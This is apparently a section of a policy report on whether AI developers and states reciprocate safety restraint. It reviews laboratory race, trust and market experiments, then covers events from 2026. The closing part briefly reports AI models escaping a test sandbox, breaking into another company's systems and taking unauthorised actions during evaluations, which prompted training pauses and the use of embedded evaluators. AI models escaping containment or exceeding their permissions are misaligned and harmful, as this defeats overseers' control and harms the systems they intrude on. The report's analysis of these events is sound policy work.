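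Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions, neither of which held. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and they expected players' attitudes to risk to affect how often they chose Unsafe.

| Maximum risk | Participants | Share of choices that were Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
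| 60% | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% |

From the second round onward, players facing a 90 percent risk chose Unsafe as often as players facing a 60 percent risk, even though they earned a quarter as much on average when both players raced.

The experimenters measured attitudes to risk by having each participant choose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to a coin flip between 2 and 70. The choice did not predict how people behaved in the race. A single choice is a crude measure, though, so attitudes to risk may still matter.

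Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent groups later, after players had not behaved as the original model predicted. Unsafe choices were significantly more common in these groups than in the other two (a caption in the paper reverses the direction by mistake). But the samples also differed in nationality, with South Africans making up 69 percent of the 10 percent groups, 23 percent of the 60 percent groups and 43 percent of the 90 percent groups. Once the researchers controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between risk levels were no longer significant. The higher rate of Unsafe play at 10 percent is therefore only weak evidence that people respond to risk.

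### Responding to the rival's last choice

When the planned tests failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in players' 2,888 choices from the second round on. The clearest was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their rival did. In the most detailed regressions, a rival's Unsafe choice raised the log-odds of choosing Unsafe by about 0.6, which multiplies the odds by about 1.8. For a player who would otherwise have a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe, the chance rises to about 65 percent.

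| Regression | Increase in log-odds after a rival's Unsafe choice | Chance of Unsafe, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler models | 0.83 to 0.86 | 70% |
| Detailed models | 0.61 to 0.64 | 65% |
| Planned model, allowing pairs to differ | 0.28 | 57% |

The last two rows apply to a player who had just chosen Safe herself. In the detailed models, players who had just chosen Unsafe seemed to respond more strongly, but the difference was not quite significant.

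The smallest estimate comes from the type of regression the researchers preregistered, and it narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.057). This model allows some pairs to play Unsafe more often than others. This matters because two impatient people who happen to meet will both choose Unsafe often, so their choices will be correlated even if neither is reacting to the other. Such differences between pairs may account for much of the association in the other models. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading any of these figures as the causal effect of one choice on the next, since both players' earlier moves affect everything that follows.

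Players may tend to match a rival's choices to avoid losing the prize, to punish a rival who has taken an unfair advantage, or because they copy what they see. The small payments don't explain the matching, because Unsafe earns 1.4 units more in a round whatever the rival does. With only two options, we can't tell whether players were reciprocating caution or defending themselves against recklessness. If a player chooses Safe 50 percent of the time after a rival's Safe choice and 35 percent after an Unsafe one, both descriptions fit equally well. A company that hopes to start a slowdown needs rivals to reciprocate caution, and would gain little if they only copied an acceleration.

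Taken at face value, the response is also too weak to make up for the progress a player loses by choosing Safe. Choosing Safe instead of Unsafe gives up half a step. If the rival then becomes 15 percentage points more likely to choose Safe, the player recovers an average of 0.15 × 0.5, or 0.075 of a step, in the next round. Later rounds would add a little more. The first mover in the leadership experiments nearly broke even, but a player who chooses Safe here would remain behind, and whoever finishes ahead by even half a step wins the full prize.

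### Players who fall behind

According to the experiment's title, falling behind leads players to choose Unsafe, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that players respond to their rival. In the simpler regressions, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, but not significantly. The expected pattern appears only when the researchers let the effect of a lead depend on what both players had just done. Summing the coefficients of their most detailed model gives the following effects for each step of lead.

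| Choices in the previous round | Change in log-odds of Unsafe per step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | −0.30 |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −0.08 |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +0.17 |
| Both Unsafe | +0.21 |

After a round in which both players chose Safe, players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe. The effect is just significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant when the same model leaves out players' first choice (p = 0.11). It is also small, since being half a step behind raises an even chance of choosing Unsafe to about 54 percent. Among players who had chosen Unsafe in the previous round, the pattern points the other way, and those who were ahead were more likely to choose it again.

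The true effect of falling behind could be larger than these figures suggest. People get ahead by choosing Unsafe, so players who habitually choose it tend to be in front. This can hide an individual player's tendency to take more risks when behind. Controlling for each player's first choice partly corrects for this, and doing so made the effect slightly stronger.

Even a clear effect would not necessarily show fear of losing, which is how Fernández Domingos and Han interpret it. In their game, only players who win or tie face a setback, so someone who expects to lose anyway can choose Unsafe at no risk and earn an extra 1.4 units each round. A calm, selfish player would therefore also take more Unsafe steps when far behind.

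Models differ on what a laggard should do when recklessness is dangerous for it too. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that a lagging state holds back from a risky technology until it catches up, provided the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. In the contest with a prize of 100, a company far behind also goes slowly, because it has little hope of winning. Players in the experiment were rarely that far behind, because a race of about nine rounds with half-step differences keeps most pairs close.

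### How well simple strategies explain the choices

Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model with four strategies. One always chooses Safe and one always chooses Unsafe. The other two copy the rival's last choice, one after starting Safe and the other after starting Unsafe. Always choosing Safe was never stable, because a copier who starts Unsafe gets half a step ahead and wins. At maximum risks of 10 and 60 percent, the stable strategies were always choosing Unsafe and starting Unsafe then copying. At 90 percent, the only stable strategy was starting Safe then copying.

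If people had learned the most profitable strategy, Unsafe choices should have almost disappeared at 90 percent, but they made up more than half of the total. The model fits the data best when imitation is very noisy. A player who sees someone else earning 50 units more copies that person only 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The four strategies are a reasonable description of what players might have been doing, but a fit with so much randomness doesn't show that players used them.

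Players played only one race, so they had little chance to learn, and the prize was worth £2. Executives at an AI company have more time to think and far more to lose, so they may respond more consistently to the prize, the danger or both.

### Private risk and visible rivals

In this game, a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so choosing Safe helped the rival only by leaving her more of the round's income and a better chance at the prize. This was more like slowing down to let a competitor keep up than like funding safety research that everyone can use. If the danger were shared, each player would have a further reason to want the other to be careful. She might also get angrier at a reckless rival, or decide that being careful alone was pointless. The experiment had no treatment that could distinguish these reactions.

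The experiment also had no comparison group without a prize, since all pairs raced for the same prize under the same rules. Players may have chosen Unsafe because they wanted to win, but the small payments in every round also rewarded that choice. A version that kept those payments and removed the prize would separate these two motives.

In the experiment, the players in every pair could see each other's choices. For AI developers, the most important missing comparison is with rivals who can't. Hiding the choices might have reduced Unsafe play, because players could no longer react to a rival's reckless step. It might also have increased Unsafe play, because players could cut corners unnoticed and would have no reason to trust that their rival was being cautious.

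Showing players their rivals' choices may also have a different effect from showing them their rivals' progress. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, revealing capabilities makes a race safer when chance plays a large part in who wins, because states that find they are far apart compete less. It makes the race more dangerous when a small lead is enough to win, because states that find they are close cut safety to get ahead. But the model covers only information about capabilities, and assumes that no state can observe a rival's safety level before choosing its own.

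An embedded evaluator could in principle confirm how much time and computing power a company has spent on safety without revealing how close its next model is to a competitor's. Rivals could then match that contribution without learning that they might win by rushing at the end. This would be harder with pacing, because a company that proves it has delayed a training run also reveals that its rivals have time to catch up.

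## Do teams, companies and governments reciprocate as individual subjects do?

Teams and executives often return cooperation in experiments, but teams seem to be more influenced than individual students by whether cooperating benefits them. Experiments on officials show that they will refuse an unfair share even when refusing leaves them worse off, which is different from returning cooperation. Pairs of students keep cooperating when they face the same opponents every round, but soon stop when they face new ones. In experimental markets, two sellers can learn to limit competition between them over many rounds, but four rarely do. The evidence on states is harder to interpret because rival governments often react to the same events, which can look as if they are reacting to each other.

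### Teams of students

Charness and Sutter (2012), in *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions*, reviewed experiments that compared groups with individuals and concluded that groups are more likely to choose what standard game theory predicts. They say this matters outside the laboratory because a firm is a set of interacting and overlapping groups, and committees often decide economic and military policy (article opening reproduced in Conversable Economist, *Are groups more rational than individuals*, 2012).

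Selfish players would defect in a single meeting but often cooperate if they expected to meet again many times. A more calculating player may therefore cooperate less than an ordinary student in a one-shot game and more in a repeated one.

*Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues, 2003) combined 130 comparisons between groups and individuals in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where players have reasons both to cooperate and to compete. Groups were generally more competitive towards each other than individuals were. Wildschut and colleagues attribute this to greater fear and greed between groups.

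Fear here is the worry that the other side will take advantage of you, and greed is the wish to take advantage of them. In the two-player game with the payoffs of the 20-token game, a player who cooperates with a defector gets 8 instead of 20, so she loses 12 by misplacing her trust. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 44 instead of 32, so she gains 12 by exploiting the other's trust.

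An AI company that can verify a rival's pause has less reason to fear that the rival is still pressing ahead with development. But verification does not reduce greed, and may increase it, because a rival known to have paused is easier to overtake.

Results for teams are more mixed in public goods experiments. *Teams contribute more and punish less* (2016) reports that teams of three gave more than individuals when nobody could punish. Sauermann (2014) found that groups deciding by majority rule gave about as much as individuals, while groups that needed unanimity gave significantly less, possibly because a single free rider could block a contribution. If a fifth of people are free riders, about half of three-person teams will contain at least one.

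Teams also cooperate more when they expect to keep dealing with each other. In another experiment, pairs of people played a repeated public goods game against other pairs. Pairs that kept the same opponents sustained high contributions, while individuals who kept the same opponents gave steadily less. Pairs that met new opponents every round quickly cut their contributions. This looks like strategic reciprocity, because the pairs cooperated when they could expect something back from the same people.

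### Whether teams match contributions

*Are dyads conditionally cooperative?* (Morone and Temerario, 2016) repeated the original Zurich experiment with 32 two-person teams at the University of Bari. Each team decided as a single player and filled in one table.

| Pattern in the table | Teams in Bari | Individuals in Zurich |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator | 34% | 50% |
| Free rider | 19% | 30% |
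| Hump-shaped | 22% | 14% |
| Other | 25% | 7% |

The Bari teams were less often conditional cooperators than the Zurich students, but also less often free riders. The samples are small enough that chance could explain the difference in conditional cooperation. The teams' average single contribution was 7.0 tokens, almost the same as the 6.9 calculated from the Zurich figures. No team exactly matched the others' contributions.

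Morone and Temerario did not test individuals in Bari, so their results can't show how deciding in pairs changed behavior. The 34 percent is well below the 62 percent in Thöni and Volk's pooled data, but those data cover many countries and different rules for classifying people.

If a fifth of students would free ride on their own, only 4 percent of random pairs would consist of two free riders, and another 32 percent would contain one. Since 19 percent of the teams gave nothing at any entry, free riders may have got their way in nearly half of the mixed pairs. This is speculative, because nobody recorded what the members would have done alone, but it suggests that a few sceptics can determine what a whole organisation does.

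Teams may also be more willing than individuals to accept rules that bind them. In *The Individual-Team Discontinuity Effect on Institutional Choices* (Kamei and Tabero, 2022), subjects voted on formal fines in a repeated public goods game, and teams chose fines high enough to deter free riding much more often than individuals did. This fits Charness and Sutter's conclusion about groups, since a high enough fine makes contributing the selfish choice. It also suggests that a company unwilling to match a rival voluntarily might still vote for a rule that made both contribute.

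### Chief executives

The people who run companies could be more selfish than students if business rewards selfishness. Fehr and List (2004) tested this in *The Hidden Costs and Returns of Incentives* with 76 chief executives of Costa Rican coffee mills and 126 students at the University of Costa Rica.

They used a trust game in which two anonymous players started with 10 units each. The sender could pass any of her units to the receiver, and the experimenters tripled whatever she sent. The receiver then chose how much to give back. A selfish receiver would keep everything, so a sender who expected this would send nothing. Each unit was worth $2 to the executives and $0.20 to the students, so that both groups would take the game seriously.

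| | Students | Executives |
|---|---|---|
| Units sent, out of 10 | 4.0 | 5.9 |
| Share of the tripled amount returned | 32% | 44% |
| Sender's final earnings | 10.5 | 11.8 |
| Receiver's final earnings | 17.5 | 20.1 |

The executives trusted more and returned more than the students. Executive senders ended up 1.8 units better off than if they had sent nothing, compared with 0.5 units for student senders.

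For a company thinking of going first, the return on one more unit matters more than the average return. In the regression that Fehr and List consider most appropriate, executives gave back about 0.93 of a unit more for each extra unit sent, and students 0.94. In one simpler regression, executives responded more strongly than students (1.2 against 0.79), but in another the two groups were close (1.2 and 1.13). The executives were clearly more generous overall, but it is less clear that they responded more to extra trust. At a return of 0.93, a sender nearly recovers her last unit, much as the leader nearly broke even in Güth and colleagues' experiment.

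As in the public goods game, a receiver may have motives other than repaying trust, such as a dislike of unequal earnings. Fehr and List's second version of the game is better evidence of reciprocity, because it changes what the sender's choice shows about her attitude to the receiver.

In that version, senders named the amount they wanted back and could threaten a fine of 4 units if the receiver returned less.

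| What the sender did | Returned by students | Returned by executives |
|---|---|---|
| Had no power to threaten a fine | 32% | 44% |
| Could have threatened a fine but did not | 53% | 61% |
| Threatened a fine | 35% | 33% |

Receivers gave back most when the sender could have threatened them with a fine but chose not to. A selfish receiver would give back the same amount in this case as when the sender had no power to fine, since she can't be fined in either. Senders who made no threat also sent more money, but the difference remains when Fehr and List compare receivers who got the same amount. Even so, 61 percent of executives and 79 percent of students threatened the fine.

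The evidence that threatening a fine reduces returns compared with having no fine available is weaker. The students returned about as much in both cases, and the drop among executives was significant only at the 10 percent level. The fine was also so small that a selfish receiver would return at most 4 units to avoid it. A large regulatory penalty could still change companies' behaviour even if they resented it.

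These executives also differ from an AI company's board. They ran coffee mills, most of them took part at an industry conference, and they played with their peers for their own money. An executive deciding on a safety budget spends shareholders' money and has to persuade colleagues, any of whom may be less trusting than she is. The coffee executives were also older, richer and more often male than the students, so running a company may not explain why they behaved differently.

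### Officials and negotiators

Policy elites are also willing to give up money in response to how others treat them. *The role of self-interest in elite bargaining* (LeVeck, Hughes and colleagues, 2014) compared 132 college students with 102 people who averaged 21 years' experience in international diplomacy or policy strategy. Of the 102, 67 had held senior government positions, including former members of the US House of Representatives, 27 were company strategists, and 8 worked for think tanks and other non-governmental organisations.

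Each subject played an ultimatum game. One player proposed how to divide a lottery prize of $100, and the other stated the smallest share she would accept. If the offer was less than that, both got nothing. A selfish responder should accept almost any amount, because refusing leaves her with nothing.

On average, the elites offered $43 and demanded at least $31, while the students offered $39 and demanded at least $25. Elites with more experience demanded more.

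The elites' higher demands are more surprising because they were more patient than the students and better at anticipating other players' choices, and people with these traits generally demanded less. A person's demand was about $0.57 lower for each additional time they chose a larger, later payment. The elites made 3.4 more such choices than the students, so we would expect them to demand about $2 less, but they demanded $6 more.

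The results of LeVeck and colleagues suggest that officials might reject a joint slowdown that they thought favoured the other side, even if it would make their own country safer. The results don't show that officials would match a rival's safety effort, because refusing an unfair share is closer to retaliation than to returning a favour. LeVeck and colleagues also cite research that found no link between rejecting low offers and cooperating in other games.

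Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and colleagues (2014), in *Decision Maker Preferences for International Legal Cooperation*, asked 509 university students and 92 members of the US policy elite about a hypothetical trade treaty. Some subjects read that an independent mechanism would promptly punish countries that broke the rules, and others read that no formal punishment existed. The punishment mechanism made subjects more willing to ratify. Subjects who were better at anticipating others' moves were also more willing to ratify, and this effect was twice as large as that of the punishment mechanism. Patient subjects preferred treaties with more members and larger long-term benefits. The elites showed similar patterns.

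The researchers assigned the punishment mechanism at random but could only measure people's strategic skill, so the apparent effect of skill may partly reflect education or another trait associated with skill. The survey told subjects that each country would gain more from joining if others joined and complied, so a person who reasoned well should have favoured the treaty out of self-interest. In a race where a rival's restraint creates a chance to get ahead, the same skill might lead that person to oppose a treaty.

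*Elite decisionmaking and international law* questions whether students or members of the public can show what experienced decision-makers would do, since many lack the knowledge to imagine themselves in the role. *How Do Politicians Bargain?* shows that larger elite samples are possible. It describes an ultimatum game with 1,100 sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany, Switzerland and the United States. Even these studies measure what officials choose alone, without their advisers, ministries or voters.

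### Sellers in experimental markets

Unlike these studies, market experiments include rivals who repeatedly compete for the same customers. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth (2015), in *From Imitation to Collusion*, had students act as competing companies for 1,200 rounds of four seconds each. Each company chose how much to produce. The price was 100 minus the total output, and each unit cost 1 to make.

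Cooperation in this game means holding back output so that everyone can sell at a higher price. With two sellers, total profit is highest if each produces 24.75 units. But the most profitable output for one seller is

(99 − others' total output) / 2

so if her rival produces 24.75, she does best with about 37. If her rival produces 33, she should also produce 33, and this is the equilibrium of a single round. When a rival cuts output from 33 to 24.75, a selfish seller with no thought for the future therefore expands. In the terms used for technology races, restraint is a strategic substitute, which makes these markets a closer parallel to pacing than the linear public goods game is.

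The table shows sellers' possible and actual earnings per round. The third row follows from the formula above, and the fourth applies Reuben and Suetens' condition for repeated games, assuming any breach ends cooperation for good.

| | Two sellers | Four sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Profit each if all hold back | 1,225 | 613 |
| Profit each in the one-round equilibrium | 1,089 | 392 |
| Profit from expanding while the others hold back | 1,378 | 957 |
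| Chance of another round needed to sustain restraint | 53% | 61% |
| Average profit, first 50 rounds | 729 | 112 |
| Average profit, last 400 rounds | 1,135 | 222 |

Sellers in both kinds of market competed fiercely at first. Three of the six two-seller markets then settled at the output level that maximised joint profit, while the other three stayed near the one-round equilibrium. None of the six four-seller markets settled at the cooperative level. Their sellers earned more as the game went on, but output stopped falling after about 600 rounds, and in the last 400 rounds they still earned little more than half of the one-round equilibrium profit.

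Six markets of each kind is a small sample, but other experiments had similar results. *Two Are Few and Four Are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2004) reviewed shorter games and concluded that four sellers are usually enough to prevent tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices high without an agreement. *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies* (Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr, 2018) combined earlier results with two new experiments involving 368 participants. Tacit collusion decreased from two sellers to three, and again from three to four.

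Another possible explanation, given in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, is that the number of sellers matters mainly because it changes their incentives or makes some outcomes more obvious to aim for. The payoffs above give this some support, since expanding while the others hold back raises a seller's profit by 12.5 percent in a market of two and by 56 percent in a market of four. But the chance of another round needed to make holding back worthwhile rises only from 53 to 61 percent, and the chance should be well above both figures for sellers who know that 1,000 rounds remain. Changing incentives therefore seem unlikely to explain the whole difference. Four sellers also have more trouble settling on a common level of output without talking, and none of them can punish one rival for expanding without hurting the other two.

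Talking should help if the difficulty is partly one of coordination. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, compared markets in which price-setting sellers could communicate with markets in which they could not. Communication raised profits whatever the number of sellers, and raised them most in medium-sized groups. Two sellers can often collude without communicating, and large groups may not sustain collusion even when they can talk.

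Most of these sellers were students. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* also describes a 2014 experiment by Waichman and colleagues that included managers. Without communication, two sellers cooperated more often than three, but among the managers the difference was not statistically significant. Having fewer sellers may therefore increase cooperation less reliably among experienced decision-makers, though the sample could also have been too small to detect a difference.

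### Seeing a rival's profits

Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2000), in *Does information about competitors' actions increase or decrease competition*, found that sellers who saw what each rival had done and earned competed harder than sellers who saw only the average quantity or price.

Imitation could explain this. Suppose one seller in the two-seller market holds back at 24.75 units, while the other produces about 37. The first earns 919 and the second 1,378. If the first seller copies the more profitable one, both produce about 37 units and earn 919 each. The first seller earns the same as before, and neither seller is holding back any longer.

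By contrast, showing individual contributions helped in some public goods experiments, because it could give people a generous example to follow. Huck and colleagues showed actions and profits together, so their comparison doesn't reveal which made sellers more aggressive. The result is still a warning for AI, since rivals may want to copy a company that skips safety work and grows quickly. However, sellers in Oechssler and colleagues' experiment also saw individual profits, and those in half of the two-seller markets still learned to cooperate.

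### Cooperation at the customers' expense

Cooperation between sellers means higher prices for their customers. When two sellers in this market move from the one-round equilibrium to full restraint, the price rises from 34 to 50.5 and sales fall from 66 units to 49.5. Together the sellers gain 272, while buyers lose 953, measured by the gap between what they were willing to pay and what they did pay.

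This is one reason that competition law forbids companies from agreeing on prices or output. Authorities in the United States and Europe also intervene in mergers that would make tacit collusion more likely, according to *Tacit Collusion*, a review of the experimental evidence. Tacit collusion is generally legal, because each company decides alone.

An agreement between AI developers to delay their models would also restrict what customers can buy. Its purpose could be different, since everyone, including customers, would benefit if the delay prevented a serious accident. But an authority would have to judge whether the companies were reducing danger or protecting their profits, and a company that wanted less competition would have a strong incentive to present the delay as a safety measure.

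The law therefore makes some kinds of safety cooperation easier than others. A company can usually respond to a rival's longer testing by lengthening its own, which is a simple case of conditional cooperation. Agreeing with three rivals on a release date is much riskier, although Fonseca and Normann's results suggest that groups of that size gain a good deal from talking. A government could remove the conflict by setting the rule itself or by explicitly permitting agreements on safety.

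### What citizens want from their governments

Climate policy is the best-studied case of reciprocity between states over a shared danger. In 2014, Tingley and Tomz found that citizens of the United States and 25 other countries had little enthusiasm for a policy of restraining fossil fuel use if, and only if, other countries did the same. People were more willing to impose economic sanctions on polluting countries or shame them publicly, especially if those countries were breaking a treaty.

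Tingley and Tomz call the first policy intrinsic reciprocity because a country responds to others within climate policy, and the second extrinsic because it responds in another area, such as trade. Sobel uses "intrinsic reciprocity" differently, to refer to a person's motive.

Later surveys complicate the result. Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer (2019) reported that support for the Paris Agreement in the United States and China held up well when people learned that other countries might miss their targets. Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout (2022) reported that people approved more of costly climate policies if other countries adopted them too. These findings are compatible, because a person may prefer joint action without wanting her own country to give up when another fails.

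Voters like these would make a cooperative government more forgiving than most laboratory subjects, and it would not abandon its efforts the first time another country fell short. A foreign government would also have less hope of changing that country's policy by cooperating first. But climate change is not a race, and no country gains permanent power over the others by emitting more. People might insist more strongly on matching if they saw a rival's AI programme as a military threat.

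Public opinion is also only one influence on policy. Aklin and Mildenberger argued in 2020 that governments adopt climate policies largely regardless of what other countries do, and that domestic conflicts between those who gain and those who lose from the policies explain much of what governments choose. If the same applies to AI, a government's safety rules may depend more on its own companies, workers and voters than on a rival government's restraint.

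### Reciprocity between superpowers

Political scientists have looked for reciprocity between governments by coding news reports of their actions on a scale from hostile to cooperative. They then test whether one government's actions predict another's later actions, after accounting for how the second government usually behaves. Goldstein and Freeman's 1990 book *Three-Way Street* applied this method to the United States, the Soviet Union and China during the Cold War. It found evidence of reciprocity, so even states with a long history of hostility may return cooperation.

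However, two governments can seem to reciprocate when both are reacting to something else. Suppose a war in a third country makes both of them more hostile, but one reacts in March and the other in April. In the record, the second will appear to have retaliated against the first. Allowing for each government's past behaviour doesn't solve this problem, because the war is new to both. News reports also cover public gestures better than secret programmes, where much of the competition takes place.

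The nuclear reductions of 1991 show why it is hard to tell whether governments reciprocate. On 27 September, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy many of its short-range nuclear weapons, without waiting for a treaty. Eight days later, Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar Soviet measures. The speed and close resemblance of his announcement strongly suggest that he was responding to Bush. But a failed coup in Moscow that August had also given both governments an urgent reason to worry about who controlled those weapons.

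Governments sometimes don't reciprocate restraint. In August 1985, the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons and invited the United States to do the same. The United States continued to test, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987 after extending its pause several times. The United States wanted tests for its own weapons programmes, and the Soviet pause did not remove that reason. Difficulty in detecting tests can't alone explain the American response, because other states could detect most underground explosions.

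### Few rivals and long relationships

The case for expecting reciprocity out of goodwill is weaker for organisations than for students, while the case for expecting it out of self-interest is stronger. Fehr and List's experiment with executives shows that senior people can be generous, but generosity is a personal motive. A committee may not agree to act on it, and it may be lost when the executive leaves. A commercial or strategic reason to match a rival remains when the leadership changes.

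AI companies and states deal with each other for years, and teams cooperated best in such lasting relationships. Patience also helps, and LeVeck and colleagues found that policy elites were more patient than students. These advantages last only while each side expects to remain a serious competitor.

Organisations also respond slowly, which makes cooperation harder to sustain, just as slow detection does. A student in an experiment can respond to a rival's move within seconds, whereas a company may need months to learn what a competitor did, discuss it and change its plans.

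Having few competitors makes mutual restraint easier only if there are very few. Two leading developers, or two governments that can each control their own companies, might learn to hold back together, as half of the laboratory pairs did. The market experiments suggest that restraint among four leading developers will usually fail unless the companies can talk or someone else enforces it. A company that slows down because its closest rival did also has to consider the third company, which may have promised nothing to either of them.

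## What have AI companies and states done when a rival showed restraint?

Between September and December 2026, AI companies quickly endorsed one another's calls for caution but seldom matched one another's sacrifices. OpenAI followed Anthropic in admitting outside assessors, and Anthropic followed OpenAI in publishing a sensitive measure of its progress. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that it had postponed a training run, but by 5 December no rival had announced a matching delay. The United States and China took steps towards a hotline for AI incidents, which would not require either country to slow down.

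### What would count as reciprocity

A company's safety measure counts as reciprocity only if it follows a sacrifice by a rival that the company could see. The company must also give something up, since otherwise it might have taken the measure anyway. And nothing else, such as an accident that alarmed both companies, should explain both acts.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. Suppose a company that reciprocates has an 80 percent chance of acting within two months of its rival, while a company that ignores its rivals has a 50 percent chance because a recent accident is pushing everyone towards caution. If the two kinds of company are equally likely beforehand, seeing a company act raises the probability that it reciprocates from 50 percent to 62 percent, which is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5). If there had been no accident and a company that ignores its rivals had only a 10 percent chance of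 acting, the probability would rise to 89 percent. Several accidents happened in the summer of 2026, so most of the evidence from that autumn is of the weaker kind.

Promises are weaker evidence than acts, because a company can easily drop a promise. But when an executive says which step by a rival prompted a promise, that gives us evidence about the cause that we can't get from the timing alone.

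### The summer pauses

Two training pauses in the summer of 2026 were probably not reciprocity, though they look like it. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, paused its most advanced training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment used for testing. About two weeks later Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that it had paused some training too.

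According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, OpenAI and Anthropic each had their own accident to deal with. Several OpenAI models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI paused for two weeks and Anthropic for several weeks. Anthropic's incidents came to light in late July, so its pause may well have begun before OpenAI announced one.

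Employees at the two companies were also pressing for the same thing. More than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to help build a mechanism for slowing development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it within hours. Nolan reports that some people in the industry credited the letter with the pauses. If they are right, the companies were responding to their staff.

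Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions. Predictability also matters for reciprocity, because a company can't easily match a pause that it learns about only near its end.

### The September essay and the replies to it

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to improve their models more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. Each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, whatever its rivals did. It could only propose the other two because they need partners.

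Within nine hours, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all endorsed the general direction. Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He added that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law to address safety.

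Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Any two other companies that paused together would therefore still have had to worry about Meta.

The endorsements came quickly partly because the executives already agreed. On 9 September, three days before Amodei's essay, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) described OpenAI as the company asking for restraint. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Altman then raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rival developers at a staff meeting. Around the same time, OpenAI published a post calling for common requirements on testing and independent assessment. So Amodei may have been responding to OpenAI as much as OpenAI was responding to him, and both may have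 been responding to the summer's accidents.

However, OpenAI's position had changed since the start of the summer. In June it argued that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must set the rules, while Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of a slowdown (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). By September Altman was willing to act before governments did. The Hugging Face breach, which happened in between, is enough to explain the change.

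### What the two companies allowed their evaluators to do

Altman's promise on evaluators is better evidence of reciprocity than the general endorsements, because it refers to a specific step that Anthropic had taken first. Anthropic began giving access to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, on 15 October, a little over a month after Amodei's commitment. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in mid-November, about two months after Altman's reply.

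Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out the company's terms for independent evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the evaluators received company equipment and desks, and Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) stresses that the company cannot veto what they publish. OpenAI described its terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

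| | Anthropic, October | OpenAI, November |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded assessors | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Much like an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Publication | METR publishes its findings and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently |
| Company's control over reports | Can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and request delays |
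| Other evaluators | SecureBio and Accenture, with less access | – |

OpenAI let in more organisations, but each works within an agreed scope and OpenAI can ask it to delay publication. We can't say which company gave up more without knowing how wide those scopes are. METR works inside both companies, which may eventually let outsiders compare them by one standard.

On 5 November METR published its first findings on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains METR's overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR disclosed this, as it had the right to do, and added that much of the missing evidence was open to several interpretations.

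Anthropic's reason for withholding the information was that it could speed up other developers. That reason makes sense for a company that wants slower progress, but a company protecting trade secrets would give it too. Either way, rivals have to trust METR's judgement because they cannot check the evidence behind it.

Funding raises another doubt about independence. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture, a consulting company, to place evaluators inside Anthropic, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that nobody has yet settled what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

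At $200 million a year, this is a large budget for safety testing, but $1 billion is only 0.1% of the trillion-dollar share offerings that OpenAI and Anthropic were each reportedly preparing. If a company admits evaluators, their findings may cost it more than their fees.

### The White House accord

After Altman's promise but before OpenAI's agreements, the US government gave companies another reason to appoint assessors. On 29 September, companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, they pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators.

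The accord makes it harder to attribute what OpenAI did in November to Anthropic's example. OpenAI had also brought in outside groups to study the Hugging Face breach before Amodei wrote about embedding such groups. OpenAI was probably already moving towards outside assessment, and Anthropic's commitment probably influenced its form and perhaps its date.

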